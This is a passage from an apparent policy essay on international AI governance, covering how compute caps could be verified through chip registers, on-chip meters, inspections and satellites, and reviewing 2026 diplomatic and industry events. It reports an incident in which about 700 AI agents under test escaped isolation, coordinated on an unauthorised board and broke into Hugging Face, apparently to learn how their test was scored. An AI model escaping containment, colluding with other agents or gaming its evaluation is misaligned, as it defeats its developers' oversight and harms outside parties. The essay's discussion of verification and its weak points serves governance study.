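The outcome depends heavily on which country hosts the run. Members could probably disable a data centre in a small state within the remaining eight months. If the state had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally outside the agreement, an attack could start a war, since the promise not to retaliate would not bind the state or its ally. Members might then wait for sanctions to work while the run continued. They would also have to decide how sure they were that the run was dangerous, because striking a harmless project would make other countries less likely to trust the agreement.

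Under Forethought's plan, the country would lose its "good standing". The members would stop trading in AI with it and withdraw its cheap access to the project's systems, its share of the profits and their promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Losing the profits alone might not deter it much. Assuming about 190 countries qualified, a country with 1% of the world's population would have about 0.08% of the shares, worth roughly $8 billion if the project were worth $10 trillion. Losing access to advanced AI would probably hurt more, unless the country expected to have its own within ten months.

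The plan's stronger answer is that the project, with far larger training runs, would probably build AGI before a country with 10,000 chips could, so that country could not use its AI to dominate the members. But a lead doesn't protect against accidents. If that country lost control of a dangerous system, the members would have to defend themselves against it, perhaps with their own AI.

With the outsider ten months from finishing its run, the project's members would also have a reason not to pause, even though they had accepted faster AI development so that they could pause when they needed to. Under MIRI's draft, members would have to decide whether to use force while their own AI development stayed frozen. Under Forethought's, they could delay that decision longer, but they might do so by spending less time on safety.

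## Engineering studies of whether compliance could be checked

The example of a country with 10,000 H100 chips assumed that American intelligence would find its data centre within two months. Every design that limits training relies on assumptions like this, and researchers have only recently begun to examine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025.

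Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks. An authority has to stop people from misusing the chips it already watches, bring every new chip into a site it watches, and find any hidden chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a government intent on cheating would exploit whichever task the authority does worst, so doing one task well can't make up for doing another badly.

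### Why inspectors would count chips

AI chips would be easier for an authority to track than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has countless other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space and are much easier to copy than chips. AI chips also come from very few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A site with 10,000 H100s also draws about 10 megawatts of power, day and night, which could help an authority find it.

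This control would weaken if another country built its own complete supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports very different views of how close China is. According to one source, Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in important areas, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs.

Chips already sold are harder to control than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But Epoch's catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for only 15% of the total, or about three million chips. Governments could do better, since Epoch used public sources and looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to have no known owner, which would be enough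 for a hundred data centres like the one in the example.

### The main checks

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods of checking compliance by whose permission they need. A government can use satellites, informants, and energy, customs and financial records without anyone's permission. Inspections need the host country's consent, and special features in chips need the manufacturers' cooperation. A country outside an agreement could refuse inspectors, so members would have to rely mainly on the methods that need no permission.

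The table below combines estimates from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from Baker and colleagues, and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart's building times assume strong political support.

| Check | What it detects | Does it exist today? | Time to build | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
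| Chip register | Chips that go missing | The methods do, but a worldwide register doesn't | Under a year | Who owns chips, and where |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that leave their declared region | Partly, but the chips may not be secure enough | 2 to 4 years | A chip's rough location |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that somebody adds, removes or alters | Yes | Under 2 years for constant monitoring | The site's layout and security |
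| Sensors and network taps | Undeclared work on declared chips | No, and some technical problems remain unsolved | 1 to 2 years for a simple design, then about a year to install | Data passing between chips |
| Meters and licences built into chips | Too much computation, or work without permission | Only some of the parts | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread | Little in principle |
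| Re-running training records | False accounts of how a developer trained a model | Only in research | Probably years | The model, data and code |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Yes, in other industries | Could start quickly | Anything else the staff know |
| Satellites and intelligence | Hidden sites | Yes | None | Anything the spies find |

### Chip registers

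Owners would first declare their chips, and inspectors would visit each site to check a random sample of serial numbers. The authority would then follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This is feasible because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The authority would need sales records, customs data and informants to find existing chips that nobody declared.

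A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, since the signal travels both ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on each chip protecting the secret key that proves its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments.

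### Monitoring inside data centres

Inspectors can count chips and watch the doors without learning anything about a company's models. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted constant monitoring of this kind at some missile factories. But a camera that shows a chip is still in its rack doesn't show what the chip is doing.

Baker and colleagues propose having each company declare how it used its chips, then checking that the declared work accounts for nearly all the available computing time. Power meters could show whether the chips were busier than the company claimed. Devices on the cables between chips could sample the data passing through and compare it with the declared work.

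Small errors in accounting for chip use matter a great deal if the limit on training is low. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours, at 40% of the chips' top speed, are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. In two months, the unexplained 5% could therefore exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same error would take about 160 years to reach the limit.

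Software may also be able to recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. In one test, it identified training correctly 95% of the time, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. As the title suggests, the two sides wouldn't need a processor they both trust. The recordings would provide raw evidence for later checks of what the chips did, but the method doesn't address undeclared chips.

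### Mechanisms on the chip

H100 chips already count their own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. One proposed design would put as many as 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would stop working properly unless an authority renewed its licence. Together, the blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

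Tampering is therefore a bigger obstacle than space on the chip. A government could examine and alter chips in its own laboratories, and chip companies have a poor record of preventing such attacks. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security features of chips made by Intel and AMD. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

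*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't have to resist every attack as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. Even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time without leaving traces. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more serious, because every chip in the production run would have it.

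Whoever issues licences that expire could shut down another country's AI industry by refusing to renew them. This check would therefore give an authority power that would be dangerous if the authority were captured. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown. Others would let inspectors see each licence request but not refuse it.

### Training records

A developer can regularly save copies of the model during training, along with a record of the training data. Inspectors can then pick random sections of the record, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check whether they get approximately the same result.

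They could probably catch widespread falsification without repeating many sections, but they would probably miss a small amount. If a developer had falsified 5% of the sections, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false section. If it had falsified only one section in a thousand, the chance would be about 6%. The method also assumes that repeating a false section would expose it, and researchers haven't yet proved that a developer couldn't invent a record that passes.

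Without protection, this check would expose a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running it in a sealed computing centre. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the country under inspection would control the doors and cables and let out only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". It would be a much more complicated version of the INF Treaty's missile-factory sensor. The British AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic, although the hardware might not withstand an attack by a state.

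### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Large AI projects employ many people who might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. For a trusted group of 20, it would be 18%. As AI takes over more of the engineering, projects may need fewer people, which would weaken this check.

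Rewards can encourage people to report violations. An American programme for reporting financial crimes pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million after the bank paid $415 million to settle the case. A government that was secretly breaking an AI treaty would probably watch and threaten its staff, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person. Limiting the questions to possible violations would protect some of the employer's other secrets.

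Intelligence agencies can look for violations without a country's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them, and an AI authority would probably depend on them too. Smaller countries would then have to trust American or Chinese evidence that they couldn't fully check.

Satellites are useful mainly for finding large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs big cooling towers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones. They warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they can't rule out that a determined government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

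### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers: features on the chip, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each could eventually cover all the main tasks by itself. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. Only the three layers that depend on people are close to ready, and together they would catch it 88% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because a government that controls its staff tightly might defeat all three at once.

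Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who live at a data centre can do some of what a secure chip would do. Scher and Thiergart concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, although most of the methods the pair examined still required years of research. But inspectors would learn more about the site than a secure chip would reveal, and fear of such exposure has prevented other arms agreements.

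### How a cap on compute weakens

All these checks could work perfectly and still fail to prevent a dangerous AI if better training methods have made the limit they enforce out of date. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times as much compute as the cap allows, and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, developers need only 1/*g*ᵗ as much compute as before. They can build the system within the cap when *g*ᵗ = 100, so:

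*t* = ln 100 / ln *g*

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until the cap allows the dangerous system | Extra years from a cap ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The first row is close to the eight-month halving that Carlsmith cites, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. The other rows use assumed rates to show how much the results depend on the rate.

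In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a faster rate of improvement than earlier studies had, though their result was broadly consistent with those studies. No single test can compare old and new models, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on an old test, while older models may get nothing right on a new one. The researchers therefore used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place each model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. With this scale, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test and estimate how much less compute the later one needed for the same ability.

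Estimates can differ because researchers define the same ability differently. A method that helps a lot with mathematics may do little for writing, so the estimate depends on which tests they include. Ho and colleagues put results from different tests on one scale, but found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on an image-based test.

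Another reason is that developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, a process called distillation. If researchers count only the small model's compute, they leave out the compute used to train the large one, and efficiency seems to have grown enormously. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the small model GPT-4o mini scores 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4 at 1.60. An estimate based on the least compute needed to match an old model will therefore tend to be higher than one based on how much the largest models gain from better methods.

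The relevant estimate depends on the danger. The higher rates are more relevant to stopping people from reproducing an existing system, because those people can learn from it. Progress might be slower towards a superintelligence that nobody has built, because there is no larger model to learn from.

Meters on chips would take about five and a half to eight years to develop and become widespread. The calculation also shows that even if efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed for a dangerous system would fall by a factor of at least 400 in that time. An agreement would therefore have to start with inspectors and registers, and add the meters later.

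### Whether a treaty would slow the research

A treaty could slow these efficiency gains by restricting the research behind them, as MIRI's draft would. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much difference this would make. Baker and colleagues think an agreement could limit the experiments that use the most computing power, but they call this a costly option. They doubt that any verification system could hold back a given AI ability forever, and expect that people will eventually need defences against it.

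Restrictions could make the cap in the example last about twice as long. If they cut annual growth from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the cap would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. If they cut growth from 16-fold to fourfold, the cap would last 3.3 years instead of 1.7.

A cap on compute would probably slow some research by itself, because new methods often need large experiments and companies would earn less from the results. But it would also make efficiency more valuable, since developers could no longer improve their models by using more compute. Researchers can do some of this efficiency research on paper or with a few chips, so inspectors would have little to count. An authority might have to monitor what hundreds or thousands of specialists work on, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

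### Low caps and small sites

An authority could instead keep lowering its cap as methods improve. This would preserve the margin of safety, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed limits, which differ by a factor of 1,000. The table shows roughly how many H100s would reach each limit in ten months at 40% of their top speed.

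| Proposal | Prohibited above | H100s needed | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | Very probably, unless a state hides it |
| A proposed global "pause button" | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | Not reliably |
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | No |

A high cap is therefore easier to enforce but leaves less time before better methods make it useless. The strictest limit gives the most time, but a site that could break it would fit in a shipping container. *A Narrow Path* reduces its disadvantage somewhat by requiring a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP.

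Detection gets harder at the same rate as the cap weakens. A dangerous training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 100 after 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or after 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold a year. There would also be many more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s.

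A good register of chips is much more important than satellites. If an authority tracks every chip from the factory, a hidden site can use only chips bought before tracking began or stolen afterwards. Each year without a register leaves inspectors more chips to find later. Governments could therefore gain from starting one before they agree on a cap, if they can accept others knowing how many chips they own.

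### What a cap on training misses

Inspectors who look for one huge data centre could miss a training run spread over many sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it's unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. Distributed training would still need many chips in total, so a register of chips should remain useful as searches for large buildings become less effective.

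A cap on training also does not cover inference (running a finished model). A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation for each answer, and a company can improve an existing model with further training that usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. If the original took 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³ FLOP, which is the separate limit for further training in MIRI's draft. An authority that wanted to control inference would have to keep dangerous models inside guarded data centres and monitor how customers used them. Those customers would far outnumber the few companies that carry out the largest training runs.

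Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, and users can run copies in many places and remove the safeguards. Verification can help only before publication, by showing that the developer ran the required tests. If a dangerous model is already public, an authority can try to limit the chips available to run it, but defences such as better computer security may do more good.

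### How technical work makes agreements possible

Engineers could make several of these checks less intrusive and more reliable. A secure, sealed computing centre would let rivals test each other's models without stealing them. Better sensors would reduce the unexplained 5% in the example, which would make a lower cap enforceable. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and having independent experts try to break the equipment, so that the tools have been tested by the time governments begin to negotiate.

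Research on AI safety is just as important, because someone has to decide what to check for. Scher and Thiergart used the size of a training run as a proxy for danger because methods for testing models were still too weak. With a reliable test, an authority could allow large models that are safe and forbid small ones that are dangerous. It might then need much less control over ordinary computing, which would reduce the risk of it becoming tyrannical.

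AI might eventually do some of the inspecting. Two governments could let an AI system examine each other's secrets and report only whether each had complied. Unlike a human inspector, the system could be deleted afterwards. But both would have to be confident that it was honest and that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. Scher and Thiergart also suggested training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might be as hard as alignment for much more capable ones.

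## What states, companies and publics have done

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and six American companies had promised to hire safety auditors. None of these commitments requires the chip registers, sensors or sealed computing centres that engineers have been designing. But governments and companies did more in 2026 than in 2025, and how this happened is evidence about several arguments for and against a world authority.

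In 2019, Turchin and colleagues made a prediction that is fairly easy to test. They wrote that a world government with the power to destroy AI laboratories would have little or no support if the danger was only theoretical. They thought support might come only after a spectacular accident, such as an AI-based computer virus hacking hundreds of aeroplanes and crashing them into nuclear power plants. They expected even ordinary emergency regulation to need very credible warnings, perhaps several epidemics of AI viruses, each stronger than the last. They also doubted that people could agree beforehand on what should count as an alarm.

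### The attack on Hugging Face

A milder accident happened in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to use. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

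METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed meant mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The attack is a large, public example of an old worry about alignment, that a system built to score well may pursue the score in ways its developers never wanted.

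A treaty wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. OpenAI was a legal developer running a test, and it lost control because its isolation of the agents failed. A joint project could have run the same test with the same flaw, even with all rivals banned. An authority might still have helped by requiring an outside check of the isolation beforehand and by making sure that every other developer heard about the failure quickly. The outside check would have worked only if the inspectors knew more than OpenAI's engineers about how such agents escape.

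### The United Nations

The United Nations created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the panel released a preliminary report there, stressing the need for guardrails and presenting evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions.

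The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the meeting ended. On 21 September, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre (2026) connects this warning to the attack in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against the superintelligence race.

On the same day, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Frontier models are the most advanced ones. According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), 22 leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Leaders from the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Kenya and Kazakhstan also signed.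 The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. India was also missing, as a columnist notes in *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* (The Indian Express).

The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. The leaders don't propose giving it the power to stop anyone, so it would be an inspecting agency at most. The call isn't binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

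Treaties seem to do better when a few countries negotiate them, but this initiative began with many countries and without the two that lead in AI. Its signatories still have some leverage because AI companies want to sell to them. Aguirre urges every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market, license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the use of AI to improve itself. The initiative's call doesn't threaten exclusion, but if Germany, Canada, Australia and the other signatories did so together, the threat might work somewhat like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

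The American government has consistently opposed any central authority over AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later, the American representative again opposed global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China called for restrictions and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their technological superiority through monopoly.

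China's support for restrictions deserves some caution because a country that is behind gains more from limits on the leader. The Soviet Union would have gained in this way from the ban on atomic bombs it proposed in 1946. China may still mean what it says, but a speech at the UN commits it to little, and it didn't sign the call for some of the same things.

In late November, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports, including 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN. On either count, fewer than half of the countries taking part supported the draft. China, India and Brazil voted for it, and the United States and the European Union objected.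 The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI but excludes military uses. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations. The vote is weak evidence of how many governments want AI to be safer, because opinions of Russia and disputes about sharing technology probably also influenced it. It does point to a difficulty in designing a world authority. Many governments object that too few countries have advanced AI, and a joint project with all rivals banned would reduce the number further. Those governments would presumably want a real share in the project before agreeing to it.

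The UN also works slowly. The Indian Express columnist compares AI with cyberattacks, which a UN group of experts first met to discuss in 2004. The group agreed on 11 norms in 2015, but they are still voluntary, and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. If the compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 90,000 in 11 years, the time it took to agree on those norms.

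### The United States and China

The United States and China have jurisdiction over most of the leading AI developers, so their dealings with each other matter more than any United Nations vote. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Donald Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

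The US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely, though only the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough at the summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

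The channel could be more useful than it sounds. RAND's crisis exercises showed how much a government's response to a cyberattack depends on who or what it blames. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Beijing might easily have taken it for an American operation. A call from Washington could have helped if Beijing believed it, but Beijing would have had reason to doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack would also say that an AI had escaped.

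Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to go further in the next round of talks by exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (10 November 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report of the meeting, says that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It quotes no agreement on AI. The next day, Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Xinhua's report doesn't mention these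 guardrails, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump didn't say what they would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC about a third outcome, saying both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this is not in any written statement from the talks. The agreement extends an understanding from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* discusses what would count as enough human involvement. A commander might approve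 a whole operation once or have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

This pattern fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that states avoid agreements when inspections would reveal too much. To check that a person approved an air strike, an inspector would need access to a country's military command systems, which neither side would allow. The two governments have so far preferred promises that reveal nothing to the other side. These can reduce misunderstandings, but they give neither country a reason to believe that the other has slowed down.

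### Chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Chinese customers had been able to use these chips without buying them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of an earlier ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, so China could stop those exports again.

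This dispute affects any future authority that would rely on counting chips. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which inspectors could enter only with Beijing's permission. Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if American companies don't sell them. Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, while China develops alternatives. He thinks China is probably many years behind.

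The controls might also help a world authority a little. American officials can't enforce a limit on renting chips unless they find out who rents them and where, and a world register would need much of the same information.

Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. Such a ban would conflict with Forethought's design for a joint AGI project, which puts half of the data centres abroad to guard against an American takeover.

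### Companies without an authority

The companies' conduct is better evidence of whether developers can restrain themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

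This condition in Anthropic's policy closely resembles the result of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The policy change is what the model predicts for a company that takes the danger seriously and has close rivals, though it doesn't prove that the model is right in general.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging the American government to regulate AI and slow its progress. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. According to a columnist in The Indian Express, he warned that large numbers of AI agents working together might seize the internet in six to twelve months unless companies spent more on safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier".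 He told *Fortune* that a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, equal to that of its own employees, whatever its rivals did. He asked the whole industry to slow development but did not promise that Anthropic would do so alone. Treating the two measures differently makes sense if the companies are in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. A company that admits evaluators loses little of its lead and may give rivals some of the evidence they would need before slowing down themselves. Critics suspect that large companies simply want rules that smaller competitors can't afford, and a few months of good behaviour isn't enough to rule that out.

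OpenAI has stopped some work voluntarily. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced the wider pause, which it says set it back against competitors. These pauses count against the strongest version of the argument, that companies in a race can never hold back. But OpenAI had just had serious accidents, which gave it more reason to stop than a company that hadn't yet had one, and it alone decided what to pause and when to start again.

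On 29 September, the White House announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, based on independent audits and internal controls. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on several. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

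| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of each company's board to review compliance |

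The second item seems to respond to the summer's incidents. Companies face no penalties for missing a date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset its client. None of the listed steps would require a company to publish what the auditor finds, or to stop training if the findings are bad. The accord could well make accidents like July's less likely, but it does nothing to slow the race, because a company can comply with every item and still develop AI as fast as before.

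### How far the accident changed minds

The sequence of events gives Turchin and colleagues some support. Before July, the American government's policy was to win the race and leave AI largely unregulated. By December it had an accord with the companies and a channel to Beijing, and the president was talking about joint guardrails. The 22 leaders who signed the call in September said one reason was that AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

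But nobody has proposed giving a world body the power to use force, which Turchin and colleagues thought an effective authority would need. Events so far therefore neither confirm nor refute their prediction. The attack on Hugging Face was far less serious than the crash of hundreds of aeroplanes, so it can't show what governments would do after a disaster on that scale. It shows only that talks, audits and requests for a new institution followed a serious incident without mass casualties.

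Even this modest effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events. AI was improving quickly, executives were issuing warnings, and Trump's Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections. In September, two months after the attack, Trump was still calling the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax". KJZZ links his later announcement about guardrails to growing technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. If several kinds of pressure were needed, one accident may be a weaker cause than the prediction suggests.

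Waiting for a worse accident would be a bad strategy. The accident would have to be frightening enough to make governments act but small enough for them to recover from, and nobody can ensure both. The first failure of a superintelligence might leave no survivors to learn from it. A disaster could also lead to hasty rules, or convince each government that it must get the technology before its rivals do.

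### Public opinion

Polls suggest that many people want strict limits on AI. In an FLI survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025, 64% said that developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. Only 5% preferred fast development without regulation. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. It found that 60% favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% would require developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

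Both sponsors campaign against superintelligence, so the wording deserves a close look. Almost anyone might agree that a dangerous product should be proven safe first. The answers could change if the question mentioned slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. The questions were also about limits on AI rather than who should enforce them, so a person could support a ban and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into American data centres. Both polls took place before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

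Voters had a chance to express some of these feelings in the midterm elections. KJZZ reports that supporters of both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, which have drawn criticism over noise and environmental damage. Opponents of data centres don't necessarily want an AI treaty, although a politician might win votes from supporters of either cause. Some members of Congress now go much further than the White House. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that it "can't wait until 2027".

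She was responding to an essay of 22 November by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, and that paper relies on threats of sabotage instead of a central authority. People who share the fear of superintelligence can still disagree completely about what institutions it calls for.

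### The public case against

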